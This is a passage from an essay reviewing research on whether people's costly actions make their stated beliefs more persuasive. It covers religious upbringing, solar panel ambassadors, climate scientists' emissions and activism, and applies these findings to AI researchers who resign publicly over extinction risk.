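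Other psychologists had studied how children learn to give. In a typical experiment, a child won tokens in a game alongside an adult, who either gave some of the winnings to charity or kept them, and who might also preach generosity. Children gave when they saw the adult give. Atran and Henrich conclude from this research that preaching is ineffective unless children can also watch somebody make a costly gift. The children copied deeds rather than words, as the theory predicts, but the experimenters counted the tokens they gave and didn't find out what they believed about charity. Children who were only imitating the adult, or guessing what the adult expected, would have behaved the same way.

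Harris and colleagues (2006) came closer to religion by studying children's beliefs about beings they can't see. Atran and Henrich report that children believed in the beings adults seemed to endorse through their daily actions, and doubted others. Adults wash their hands because of germs, for example, but do nothing about mermaids. However, Harris and colleagues presented their study as one about testimony, meaning what children hear from other people. Adults also talk as though germs exist, so the study can't show whether the talk or the hand-washing convinced the children.

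Martyrdom is the most dramatic evidence of belief. Few people would accept death for a god they didn't believe in, so it has a very high likelihood ratio. Citing the sociologist Rodney Stark's work on how Christianity became the majority religion of the Roman Empire, Atran and Henrich attribute its spread to martyrdom and to acts of charity, such as caring for sick non-Christians during epidemics at the risk of catching the disease. They also point to the movements of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whose members accepted prison and harassment.

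Stark accepted an estimate that the Romans killed hundreds of Christians, not thousands. If so, a few martyrs may have persuaded a great many people, which Henrich's equations don't allow. Most converts never copied the martyrs, and those who did could not influence others by repeating the act. Atran and Henrich explain such cases partly by prestige, since learners give extra weight to the commitment of people they already admire.

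The history can't show that displays persuaded people to convert. Nursing the sick also kept some of them alive and gave them Christian friends, either of which could explain a conversion. Historians are also more likely to write about religions that succeeded. The Cathars of medieval France were burned for their faith too, and their religion disappeared, though their persecutors were more thorough than the Romans.

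### What people remember from childhood

In *The Importance of Religious Displays for Belief Acquisition and Secularization*, Lanman (2012) argued from surveys and observation that people acquire religious beliefs largely by seeing others act on them. To measure such displays directly, he and Michael Buhrmester then wrote a short questionnaire that asks adults what their parents or other caregivers did during their childhood, for example whether they went to services, did religious charity work or made sacrifices for their religion.

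In two studies of 316 Americans in all, published in 2017, Lanman and Buhrmester found that people who remembered more credibility-enhancing displays were more likely to believe in God, more religious and more certain of their beliefs. This remained true after the researchers took account of how religious people's upbringing had been overall, which suggests that parents' deeds mattered in addition to their teaching. Of the participants, 46% were not religious, about twice the national figure. Lanman told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the claim is about probabilities, since some children see many displays and reject the religion anyway, and others see hardly any and embrace it.

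The Czech Republic and Slovakia offered a better comparison. They were one country for most of the twentieth century, their languages are very similar, and both spent four decades under communist governments that suppressed religion. Slovakia has remained largely religious, but the Czech Republic has become one of the least religious countries in the world. *Testing theories of secularization and religious belief* (Willard and Cingl, 2017) reports a survey of 2,022 people, about half from each country. About 8% of the Czechs and 32% of the Slovaks said they believed in a God with whom they could have a personal relationship.

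Willard and Cingl combined Lanman and Buhrmester's questionnaire with a question about how often people had gone to church at the age of 12. They then calculated how much of the variation between people these answers accounted for, beyond what country, age, education and similar facts could explain:

| What the researchers measured | Belief in God | Religious participation | Paranormal beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
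| Parents' displays and childhood churchgoing | 18% | 30% | 2% |
| Habits of thought, such as treating mind and body as separate | 8% | 4% | 21% |
| Insecurity, such as fear of crime or of failing public services | Under 1% | 3% | 3% |

The last column supports the theory. Czechs and Slovaks hold paranormal beliefs to about the same degree, and religious parents have little influence on these beliefs. This makes sense if children learn which beliefs to hold from what their parents do, because parents who go to church display belief in God, not in telepathy.

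Parents' displays and churchgoing also accounted statistically for 70% of the gap between the two countries in belief in God and 80% of the gap in religious practice. By Willard and Cingl's figures, though, churchgoing at 12 accounted for nearly two-thirds of this. A child who goes to church every week sees adults worship, but also hears sermons, makes friends there and forms a habit. The 70% and 80% are therefore best read as measures of a religious childhood as a whole, which includes watching other people's devotion.

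The researchers also looked at just the roughly 900 people raised in religious homes. Each extra unit on the questionnaire about parents' displays multiplied the odds of still being religious by 1.24, and each extra unit of churchgoing multiplied them by 1.67. For someone who would otherwise have had an even chance of staying religious, one extra unit would raise that chance to about 55% or 63%, respectively. The effects of a single unit are modest, but they are evidence that displays matter even among families who all taught their children the same kind of belief.

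Willard and Cingl don't think displays explain why the two countries first diverged, since something else must have reduced the displays. They suggest that communist restrictions had different effects because Czechs were already suspicious of the Catholic Church's political power, while in Slovakia the Church became a symbol of opposition to the regime. This would fit Henrich's model, in which a population gradually loses its belief if its public worship stays below the threshold for long enough. But whatever made Slovaks value the Church might also have made them more likely both to worship in front of their children and to pass on belief in other ways.

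In 2021 Gervais, Najle and Caluori, in *The Origins of Religious Disbelief*, reported a similar study of a nationally representative sample of 1,417 Americans. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out flattering results. They compared people alike in age, education, personality and politics. Those who scored one standard deviation lower on remembered displays (a standard deviation measures how widely scores typically vary) scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on religious disbelief. The corresponding figure was 0.13 for people more inclined to reflect before answering puzzles, and 0.05 for people worse at seeing others' points of view. Feeling secure in life made almost no difference.

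These results count against a popular view that people become atheists mainly by thinking hard about religion. Gervais and colleagues calculated that an otherwise typical American who had seen the fewest possible displays would have a 31% chance of being an atheist, compared with 20% for one with the highest possible score for reflection. Reflective people were less religious only if they had seen relatively few displays as children. Among those who had seen the most, reflection made no difference.

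The strongest predictor in the study, however, was social liberalism, at 0.44, rather than displays. Gervais and colleagues set this aside because none of the theories they were testing dealt with politics. People may lose their faith because they are liberal or become liberal because they have lost their faith, so including politics makes the other figures harder to interpret too.

A more serious problem is that this research relies on adults' memories. Somebody who has left the Church in anger may remember mainly the hypocrisy, and a devout person may remember a devout home. Present belief would then shape the memory of displays, and researchers would find a correlation even if the displays had no effect. Gervais and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. They measured both belief and upbringing by asking people about religion, so a person's general way of answering such questions affects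 both scores. This alone could make displays look more important than the puzzles, which have right and wrong answers.

Parents also pass on much besides their example, including genes. In 2005 Koenig and colleagues compared identical and fraternal male twins in Minnesota. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 12% of the variation in how religious the twins remembered being growing up, and 44% of the variation in how religious they were as adults. The share they attributed to the home the twins grew up in fell from 56% to 18%. Displays that all the children in a family see are part of that home environment, so their influence may fade considerably once people leave home. Gervais and colleagues concede that religious parents may also have religious children partly because they share a temperament.

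The Czech case is some evidence against the genetic explanation. The share of Czechs who belonged to a religious group fell from about 94% in 1950 to about 44% in 1991, far too fast for genes to be the cause. But the communist government restricted both religious teaching and religious displays, so the decline does not show which mattered more.

### Experiments with adults

Researchers can avoid the problems of memory and family by deciding at random who sees a display. Willard, Henrich and Norenzayan did something like this in a 2016 study. Participants were more likely to bet that a strange claim was true if a member of the research team, posing as another participant, behaved as if it were. This is direct evidence that a display can change what people are willing to act on. But the claim was new to the participants, who had no reason to resist it, and they may have thought the other person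 knew something about the bet.

Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018), in *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, tested people who already had a religion. They recruited 185 Irish Catholics online, all over 30, and told them that the study was about emotion and memory for news stories. Everybody read two irrelevant stories, then a third about either a priest who gave his life for others, an unrepentant abuser whom the Church had protected, or cookery. The researchers then asked directly about belief and timed how quickly people could sort words such as "God" and "angel" together with words meaning "real" or "imaginary". The speed test was meant to pick up associations that people might not admit to.

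Neither story about a priest had a reliable effect on any measure. Readers of the martyr story scored about 4 points higher on religious belief than readers of the cookery story, 42 against 38. But they also remembered more religious displays from childhood, and the difference shrank to about 1 point once the researchers allowed for that. On the speed test, both the martyr story and the abuse story seemed to nudge people slightly towards "real". The abuse story should have had the opposite effect, and neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

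Childhood displays, however, still predicted the answers to direct questions. Each additional point on the questionnaire about parents went with about half a point more religious belief. The displays did not predict results on the speed test, although another study had found that Australian atheists who remembered more displays gave more "implicitly theistic" responses. Turpin and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that a religious childhood mainly affects what people say about their religion and that the speed test is a poor measure.

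The experiment might have failed for several reasons. Turpin and colleagues suggest that displays may form beliefs in childhood and do little once those beliefs are established. They also note that people in Ireland who still called themselves Catholic after more than two decades of abuse scandals had probably found a way to cope with such news, for instance by blaming individual priests. Others may have kept a personal faith but stopped regarding priests as examples to follow, so they would not treat a priest's behaviour as evidence about God.

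Turpin and colleagues calculated that their study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect that explained about 5% of the variation in belief, and they doubted that anybody would care about a smaller one. This seems too dismissive, because an effect of that size corresponds roughly to a gap of 0.45 standard deviations between two groups, which is a lot to expect from one newspaper story. The experiment is good evidence that a single report of a priest's heroism or crimes doesn't transform the beliefs of Irish Catholics, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects or effects that build up over years.

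Real scandals provide some evidence about longer periods. UCLA Anderson Review's *Revisiting research on Catholic clergy sex abuse* describes the American scandals as a natural experiment, because they led many Catholics to reconsider how often they went to church and how much they gave to Catholic charities. However, a person who stops attending or donating may still believe in God. Turpin and colleagues suspect that hypocrisy weakens belief indirectly, by making people wonder whether they want to belong to the Church, after which some gradually give up its teachings.

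In a 2020 study in Indonesia, Singh and Henrich asked people in one community how they regarded local religious leaders who followed demanding restrictions. They found support for both Henrich's theory and costly signalling.

### Why Henrich expected less from secular beliefs

Henrich did not expect displays to work as well for secular beliefs as for religious ones, and his model suggests why. A practice spreads only if the share of believers is above c/b, so a belief that promises more can support a more demanding practice. A worshipper who believes a god's promise of eternal life has a strong reason to give up a goat, a day's work each week or even their life. Atran and Henrich point out that this may not feel like a sacrifice to someone who expects such a reward. A political movement or a diet can usually promise only benefits it might deliver in this world.

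People can also check many secular beliefs against their own experience. In the model, learners get their beliefs entirely from other people, which is roughly true of beliefs about the afterlife. But a farmer who hears that a new seed gives a better harvest can plant some. If the harvest fails, a neighbour who stakes his whole farm on the seed won't persuade him for long. Religious claims are much harder to refute, and Atran and Henrich cite a 1956 study which found that believers could become more committed after a prophecy failed.

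This reasoning applies only to secular beliefs that people can test, so it gives no reason to expect displays to fail for secular claims about distant or unprecedented events, such as the claim that AI could cause human extinction. People do not usually test scientific claims for themselves either. Turpin (2024) discusses the idea that people defer to scientists the way they defer to religious authorities. If they do, a scientist's conduct might matter to the public much as a priest's does to a congregation. But most people who believe in electrons have never seen a physicist make a sacrifice for that belief, so people can evidently defer to an institution without seeing displays.

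The best-known evidence that strict demands affect religious and secular groups differently comes from Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler, who studied 83 communes founded in the United States in the nineteenth century. They counted the sacrifices each commune required of its members, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods, personal possessions or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the secular communes showed no such pattern.

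Sosis and Bressler published this in 2003 as a test of costly signalling, which should work whatever a group's members believe. The theory's prediction failed in the secular communes, which is one reason Henrich looked for a theory in which belief plays a part. He argues that a requirement to give up meat helps a religious commune because the members and their children see people keep it and become surer of the god who demands it. A secular commune may have no comparable belief to strengthen, and its members can see for themselves whether the farm is doing well.

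But the researchers measured how long communes lasted, and nobody could ask the members what they believed. Religious communes may have attracted people more willing to put up with hardship, or had leaders whose authority was harder to challenge. Members who thought God had called them there would also have had less reason to leave after a poor harvest, even if they had learned nothing from watching one another.

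## Solar campaigners and climate scientists who follow their own advice

The best evidence that displays work outside religion comes from a campaign to put solar panels on houses. Between 2012 and 2015 the Solarize programme offered residents of towns in Connecticut a group price on panels for a limited time. In each town, a volunteer called the solar ambassador organised the publicity and urged neighbours to sign up. The programme more than tripled the rate at which people installed panels, but some ambassadors recruited far more people than others. Kraft-Todd and colleagues suspected that it mattered whether the ambassadors had bought panels themselves.

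The programme chose ambassadors mainly for their connections, so many were elected officials, town managers or members of a local clean energy task force. They did not have to install panels, and about two-thirds did not do so through the programme. Connecticut therefore had dozens of advocates recommending a purchase they hadn't made.

Ambassadors who installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not, according to the published paper, which covers 58 towns with 1.4 million residents. In a near-final manuscript, Kraft-Todd and colleagues reported a 38% difference across 56 towns. Both versions found an effect in the same direction, but its estimated size changed too much between them to be precise.

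### Why the researchers looked at roofs

Ambassadors who bought panels may have recruited more people for reasons other than their own purchase. Somebody keen enough to spend the money might also knock on more doors, and a good local installer might win over both the ambassador and the neighbours. In the manuscript, towns whose ambassador bought panels had about 19 more installations than the others. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for factors such as the number of suitable homes in the town, the panels it already had and whether the ambassador held an official post, but they had no measure of how keen the ambassadors were.

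They dealt with this by checking whether each ambassador's own roof was suitable for panels. Some roofs face the wrong way or sit in the shade, so the ambassadors who live there can't install panels even if they want to. The direction of a roof has nothing obvious to do with its owner's energy or the quality of the local installer, so comparing ambassadors by their roofs is a little like comparing two groups chosen by lottery. Economists call this kind of variable an instrument. It must influence whether people do the thing under study, and it must affect the outcome only through that.

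Ambassadors with a suitable roof were about 60 percentage points more likely to install panels through the programme. The researchers used this difference to estimate that an ambassador's own installation led to about 27 extra installations in the town. If towns where the ambassador had a suitable roof gained about 16 more installations on average, and the roof changed the behaviour of only 60% of ambassadors, then those ambassadors must account for the whole gain, which is 16 ÷ 0.6, or about 27 each. With so few towns, the margin of error is wide, from about 10 to 45.

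Shade is one reason for caution. In a wooded town, the ambassador and many residents may have shady roofs, and the town would then have fewer installations whatever the ambassador did. This is probably not the main explanation, because the simpler comparison held up when the researchers allowed for the number of suitable homes.

The second reason is more important for the theory. Ambassadors who have bought panels show that they believe in the product, but they can also explain the paperwork and show people the meter. Although the manuscript lists this extra knowledge among the things that the roof comparison rules out, the comparison doesn't rule it out, because ambassadors with good roofs are more likely to buy panels and so to gain that knowledge. The field study is good evidence that buying panels made ambassadors more persuasive, but much weaker evidence about why it did.

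### The overheard conversation

To find out why, the researchers ran three experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 200 people read about Solarize and then an appeal from an ambassador describing its benefits. Half learned that the ambassador had chosen to install panels through the programme, and half that he or she had chosen not to. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated their own likelihood of installing panels at 5.06 on average, and the second at 3.97.

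This is a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. If you drew one reader at random from each group, the one whose ambassador had panels would be keener about 70% of the time.

Participants also rated 12 statements about the ambassador's beliefs, such as that the ambassador thought the programme was worthwhile. These second-order beliefs statistically accounted for 97% of the effect. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people answered both sets of questions within a few minutes, and a participant who liked solar panels might have assumed that the ambassador did too.

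The second experiment, with 399 people, separated the ambassador's act from the ambassador's opinion. Participants again read that the ambassador had or had not installed panels, but this time they also read that they had accidentally overheard the ambassador privately praising or criticizing home solar power. If an installation persuades people because it reveals what the ambassador really thinks, it should matter much less to people who already know.

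Installing panels did matter much less this time, with an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, a third of that in the first experiment. The overheard opinion had an effect of 1.86 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. Readers averaged 4.89 on the seven-point scale when the ambassador had no panels but privately praised them, and only 2.46 when the ambassador had panels but privately doubted them.

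The last comparison counts against two other explanations. People might ignore an ambassador without panels because they dislike hypocrites, or they might take an ambassador's purchase as a sign that panels are becoming normal. Under either explanation, readers should have preferred the ambassador who had bought panels, whatever that person said in private, but they strongly preferred the one who hadn't.

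Because the researchers had randomly assigned people to the first two experiments at the same time, they could compare the results directly. They estimated that second-order beliefs accounted for 59% of the effect of installing. This figure is more trustworthy than the 97% because it doesn't depend on correlations between people's answers. The rest of the effect may come from dislike of hypocrisy, a sense of what other people do, or readers not entirely believing what they had overheard.

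The overheard remark was also evidence about solar panels. A person who runs a town's solar campaign is in a good position to know whether panels pay for themselves, so if that person privately thinks they are a bad deal, they may well be one. The experiment therefore supports the theory in a case where the advocate's opinion is a good guide to the facts. The researchers asked participants how likely they were to install panels, but not whether they thought panels were a good investment.

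The third experiment tested whether the result held beyond solar power. The researchers used a survey to choose four practices that are rare and that few people feel obliged to follow: wearing a face mask in public when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable ground cover, buying carbon offsets for flights, and buying only second-hand goods. The 1,206 participants read an appeal from an organiser who did or did not follow the practice. Those whose organiser followed it were 0.33 standard deviations more willing to do the same. In the random draw described above, the reader whose organiser followed the practice would be the more willing one about 59% of the time. The effect did not differ detectably between the four practices, and second-order beliefs again accounted statistically for most of it (89%).

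This is less than half the effect in the first experiment, but it is probably the better estimate of the effect of displays in general, since it comes from six times as many people and four practices.

In all these comparisons, the organiser who didn't act had turned down a chance to do so. A believer would be unlikely to refuse panels that suited the house and saved money, so the refusal was itself a credibility-undermining display. The experiments measured the difference between buying and refusing, which doesn't reveal how much the purchase raised the organiser's credibility and how much the refusal lowered it. An outsider who reads an AI researcher's warning usually doesn't know whether the researcher has acted on it. To estimate what a resignation adds to the warning, an experimenter would need a group who read the warning alone.

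Solarize also shows how a display can matter even when hardly anyone performs it. In Henrich's equations, a rare practice has little influence, and only about 0.3% of American households had solar panels. But each town had one advocate whom the campaign publicized to everyone there. News coverage similarly tells millions of people about a single AI researcher's resignation.

The 2021 paper *Practice what you preach* applied the theory to scientists in the open science movement, which aims to make research easier to check by, for example, publishing the data behind it. Sharing data is a promising case for the theory because it can expose a scientist's mistakes, a risk that someone who thinks openness improves science has more reason to accept than someone who only praises it. But the audience is largely other scientists, who can copy the practice and already know its drawbacks. This makes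 them more like the mushroom eater's neighbours than like the outsiders who hear about AI.

### Climate scientists and their heating bills

Climate scientists are a closer parallel to the AI researchers because they are experts who warn the public about a danger to everybody, and critics use the scientists' conduct against them. Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people think about energy, writes in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* that an audience member at one of her seminars asked why anyone should listen to her when she had flown there. She thought the question irrelevant, since her flight did not affect her findings. She then studied whether audiences agree, with David Krantz and Elke Weber.

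Their first surveys, of about 3,000 Americans, appeared in 2016. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports that people are more likely to take advice on energy from scientists who keep their own emissions low. Participants imagined a talk by a leading climate researcher, who advised them to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport. They then read one of 18 descriptions of the researcher's own habits. In one, he had a large house, a high energy bill and inefficient appliances. In another, he had a modest house and had switched to a slightly more expensive green electricity supplier.

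The researchers combined six statements into a credibility score from −1 to +1. In the version where an audience member asked about the speaker's energy use, the speaker with the modest house scored 0.55 and the one with the large house scored 0.00. The difference was large both among people who cared about climate change and among those who cared less.

Participants minded high home energy use more than flights, even though flying usually accounts for much more of a climate researcher's emissions. The likelihood ratio may explain this. A scientist who sincerely fears climate change may still have to fly to conferences, so flying reveals little about what they believe. Old light bulbs are harder to excuse. But participants may also have misjudged which activity does more harm. Audiences can judge conduct only by what they know about it, and outsiders know even less about which jobs at an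 AI company make AI more dangerous.

### Does a scientist's conduct change support for a policy?

Most climate policies that governments might adopt don't depend on individuals changing their habits. Attari, Krantz and Weber therefore asked whether a scientist's private life affects support for the policies the scientist recommends, in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019). They recruited 3,646 Americans on Mechanical Turk, who were more liberal than the country as a whole. Participants read about the same kind of talk, but the speaker also argued for one of six policies: regulating carbon dioxide, taxing it, building nuclear power stations, stabilising the population, investing in renewable energy, or improving public transport. In the question period, the speaker said they used either a lot of energy at home or only a little.

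The effect on credibility was almost as large as before, at 0.51 for the modest speaker and 0.07 for the wasteful one. The effect on policy support was much smaller, with support about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when the speaker lived modestly, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. For renewable energy, which most participants favoured anyway, the difference was only 0.07 and could easily be due to chance.

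Part of the credibility effect comes from how credibility was measured. One of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice. Anyone who has just read that he urges thrift but runs a wasteful house will disagree, even if they trust his science completely. The other statements mix sincerity ("I believe the researcher's advocacy is sincere") with authority on climate science and the quality of his advice. Participants who thought him a fraud and participants who thought him weak-willed but right about the climate would both give him a lower score.

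The paper also reports that 26 of the 34 participants who gave the speaker very low credibility opposed a carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who gave him very high credibility supported it. This is weak evidence about the effect of his conduct, because people who already wanted a carbon tax would naturally find its advocate more credible. The 0.2 points are the better measure, because participants were randomly assigned a speaker to read about.

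### A reformed past

In a second study for the 2019 paper, with 1,772 participants, the researcher had cut his emissions. Some read that he used to fly all over the world but now gave most of his talks by video and flew only twice a year, or had given up flying altogether. Others read that he once had a high energy bill but had since either changed his light bulbs and turned down his thermostat, or moved to a smaller house with better insulation and solar panels. Participants who read about any of these changes found him about as credible as people in the 2016 surveys had found a researcher with low emissions. Their own intentions to save energy also recovered.

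This is encouraging for anyone who helped to create the problem they are warning about, as Hinton and Bengio did. Participants seem to have judged the speaker by his current behavior. But a partial reform surprisingly worked about as well as a complete one. Many people with no interest in the climate buy efficient bulbs to save money, so the purchase is a weak display by Henrich's definition. Moving to a smaller house should be much stronger evidence of what the speaker believes. Either participants don't weigh acts as carefully as the theory supposes, or they only wanted to know that the speaker wasn't a hypocrite, and buying efficient bulbs was enough to assure them.

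### When exemplary conduct stops helping

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, studied advocates who go much further than their audience. Psychologists use the term "do-gooder derogation" for people's tendency to belittle someone who behaves better than they do, because the comparison makes them feel bad about themselves. Earlier researchers had found it in attitudes to vegetarians and to people who speak up against prejudice. There is also some evidence that patients avoid very healthy doctors because they expect to be judged.

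In the experiment, a fictional advocate, Katherine Branner, recommended a household energy plan that used only renewable sources and cost about 10% more. Some participants met her as a leading scientist giving a public talk and others as a neighbour. She also described how she lived, in one of three versions. In the unsustainable version, her home was among the least efficient 5%, she ate a lot of meat and she hadn't yet signed up for the plan. In the middle version, she had signed up and had cut back on meat and flights. In the exemplary version, she had signed up, her home was among the most efficient 1%, she never flew, and she ate no meat or cheese. The researchers had 2,204 participants after dropping doubtful responses.

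| Her way of life | Credibility as an expert (−1 to +1) | Credibility as a neighbour | Interest in the plan, expert (1 to 5) | Interest in the plan, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Exemplary | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The expert lost much more than the neighbour by not following her own advice. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard, which would make conduct matter more for AI researchers than for ordinary people who worry about AI. Despite her knowledge, the expert was no better overall than the neighbour at raising interest in the plan.

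Going from a somewhat sustainable life to an exemplary one added nothing to her credibility, and interest in the plan fell slightly. If exemplary conduct made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 9% of the time. The evidence that it puts people off is therefore weak, and it is safer to conclude only that it didn't help.

Do-gooder derogation is one explanation, but a simpler one is that giving up cheese is no evidence about whether an energy plan is worth the money, so an observer had no reason to trust Branner more for it. Her most revealing act was buying the plan she was recommending, which she had done in both of the better versions.

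If derogation is real, it probably comes more from AI researchers' colleagues than from outsiders. A member of the public who hears that someone has resigned from Anthropic doesn't work there and need not feel reproached. A colleague who shares the researcher's fears but has stayed might well feel reproached, and might look for reasons to think less of the person who left.

In 2016, Attari and her co-authors urged climate researchers to cut their emissions. In the Behavioral Scientist essay, she calls this advice incomplete because people have jobs and distant families, and a critic can always name something more they could have given up. She now recommends doing what one can and talking about it.

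### Scientists who protest

Using less electricity is fairly private, but some climate scientists have done things that look more like a public resignation. *Narratives of hope and concern?* recounts that police arrested the NASA scientist Peter Kalmus in 2022 after he chained himself to a JPMorgan bank in Los Angeles over its investments in fossil fuels. Kalmus told onlookers that scientists had been trying to warn people for decades and that nobody had listened. An arrest is unpleasant and can damage a career, so few people would seek one for a danger they didn't believe in.

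Many scientists worry that they will lose their reputation for objectivity if they engage in activism. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear of losing the trust of colleagues, who alone can judge whether the work is sound.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested whether a scientist's involvement in a protest changes public opinion. They settled their predictions and methods before collecting data. In October 2024, 2,856 Americans, broadly representative of the country in age and sex, read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. Only ordinary citizens took part in one version, an environmental scientist called Dr Alex Fraser endorsed the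 protest in another, and he joined it in the third. Participants then said whether they wanted more offshore drilling and how much they supported the activists and trusted environmental scientists. They could also donate part of a possible $100 prize to a climate charity.

Fraser's involvement made no detectable difference to views on drilling or to donations. The data were about 44 times more probable (the Bayes factor) if his involvement had no effect on views about drilling than if opposition was highest when he joined the protest, lower when he only endorsed it, and lowest without him. His involvement did not affect trust in environmental scientists either. Trust in Fraser may have been slightly higher when he joined the protest than when he only endorsed it, but the evidence for this was weak.

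This result is a problem for anyone who hopes that dramatic acts by scientists will change public policy. The difference between endorsing a protest and joining it is also close to the difference between words and deeds, so this study is a better analogy for a resignation than the Solarize experiments are. But many readers seem to have barely noticed the scientist. When the researchers asked readers to describe the article briefly, only 29% of those who had read about Fraser mentioned a scientist endorsing or joining the protest. A short article about a crowd also conveys one person's sacrifice poorly, whereas Coxon was the main subject of the news stories about his resignation.

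Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, found that activism can somewhat harm scientists' credibility. Each participant read profiles of two climate scientists, one an activist and one not. In the first study, 491 Americans rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, though no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people judged a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience similarly, compared with one who only taught and did research, and they also trusted the activist's field less.

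The two sets of results are compatible. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who endorsed it, so both had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist scientist with one who had not taken a side. They also had each participant judge both scientists, which can reveal small differences.

The wording of the profiles may matter too. In the first study, the activist said that the research was closely aligned with personal passions and politics. This gives readers reason to suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's background has distorted their view of the facts. Readers may have reacted to that admission rather than to the rallies. In that case, a display could make people more confident in a scientist's sincerity but less confident in their judgement.

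The remedy a scientist proposes may also affect trust. Thürmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing newspaper articles that suggested education campaigns. The gain disappeared when they called for regulation and legal requirements. AI researchers who resign often want governments to take fairly drastic action, so the climate findings give them some reason to expect resistance simply because of what they propose.

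### Trusting, copying, supporting and believing

Very few of these researchers asked whether a display makes people believe a factual claim. Friedman came close in a 2024 experiment, which both Dablander and colleagues and Thürmer and colleagues describe. Undergraduates read a mock newspaper article about "wind stilling", a slowing of the world's surface winds as the climate changes. Those who read that the scientist in the article had engaged in civil disobedience saw a greater risk to humanity, by around 0.35 standard deviations, than those who read that the scientist had only urged people to act. Both groups found the scientist about equally credible.

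This combination makes sense if the readers already trusted the scientist. They would then have learned from the arrest how serious the scientist thought the danger was, and a question about trust would not measure that second-order belief. But the readers were college students, mostly left-leaning and already in favour of environmental action, so they had little reason to resist the message. Wind stilling was also probably new to them, so they would have had no earlier opinion to defend.

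*Conservation Spillovers* (2019), an economic study, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. It used the rapid spread of rooftop solar panels, a large survey, and differences in the financial incentives to install panels. Better incentives lead more people to install panels for reasons that have little to do with local opinion about the climate, so the incentives serve the same purpose as the ambassadors' roofs. Visible panels increased belief in basic climate science. The study was set in Australia, where many households could expect panels to save them money, so onlookers could easily have explained their neighbours' behaviour that way. They seem to have treated the panels as a sign of concern anyway. However, some of those who changed their minds may have owned panels themselves and come to believe in the cause after paying for them.

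| What the researchers measured | What the advocate's conduct did |
|---|---|
| Copying a behaviour | Kraft-Todd and colleagues: 62.8% more solar installations in real towns, and more willingness to follow each practice in the experiments |
| Supporting a policy | Attari and colleagues: a small increase for five of six climate policies. Dablander and colleagues: no change |
| Trusting the speaker | Attari and colleagues: a large increase for a low-emission researcher. Thürmer and colleagues: a small loss for activists |
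| Believing a factual claim | *Conservation Spillovers*: more belief in climate science where panels were visible. Friedman: a greater perceived risk among undergraduates |

The strongest evidence concerns copying, the outcome that applies least to AI. A Connecticut resident could buy solar panels because the ambassador evidently thought they were a good deal, without forming any opinion about global warming. An outsider can't copy a resignation from an AI company, but can trust the researcher, support a law or believe the risk claim, and the evidence is weaker for each of these in turn. Even public support for a law may not get it passed, since legislators respond more to organised activists than to public opinion, as Attari and colleagues acknowledge.

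All 3,646 participants in their 2019 survey read about either the thrifty researcher or the wasteful one, then said whether they thought climate change was happening. Comparing the two groups' answers would have tested whether the researcher's conduct changed their belief in climate change itself, but the paper instead uses the answers to help explain why some people trusted him, supported his policies or planned to save energy more than others did. Most Americans had heard a great deal about the climate by 2017, so one researcher's energy use would probably not have changed their minds much. Far fewer people have a settled opinion about whether AI could cause human extinction, so a display might affect them more.

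## Resigning, changing research and giving money as displays

A solar panel is fairly clear evidence of what its owner thinks of solar power. The acts of AI researchers are harder to interpret, because people leave jobs, change direction and give to charity for many reasons. To compare these acts, it helps to ask whether the act fits the person's stated beliefs, how likely someone without those beliefs would be to do it, what the person gave up, and what other motives could explain it. The second question matters most, and the last two help an outsider answer it.

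A researcher might leave a company because AI could kill everyone, because the company is careless, or because they could do more good elsewhere. Where they go next often helps to show which reason applied. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024. In a post that Lichtenberg compares with Coxon's, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. His move to a competitor mainly suggests that he thought OpenAI was handling the danger worse than Anthropic was, though he may well fear extinction too.

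### Jacob Coxon's unvested shares

Many of the best-known researchers who left AI companies with a public warning had worked on safety. Coxon had instead spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model acquires general abilities from large amounts of text. He told TIME, in an interview reprinted by the newspaper The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he left because he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was "not under control". No single discovery had prompted his decision.

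His resignation therefore fits the risk claim unusually well. A safety researcher who feared catastrophe could reasonably decide to stay, because the company may lose a safeguard if they quit. But a pretraining researcher with the same fear is helping to bring catastrophe closer, so the obvious response is to stop. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. If he had thought only that Anthropic was careless, he could have gone to a competitor, as Leike did.

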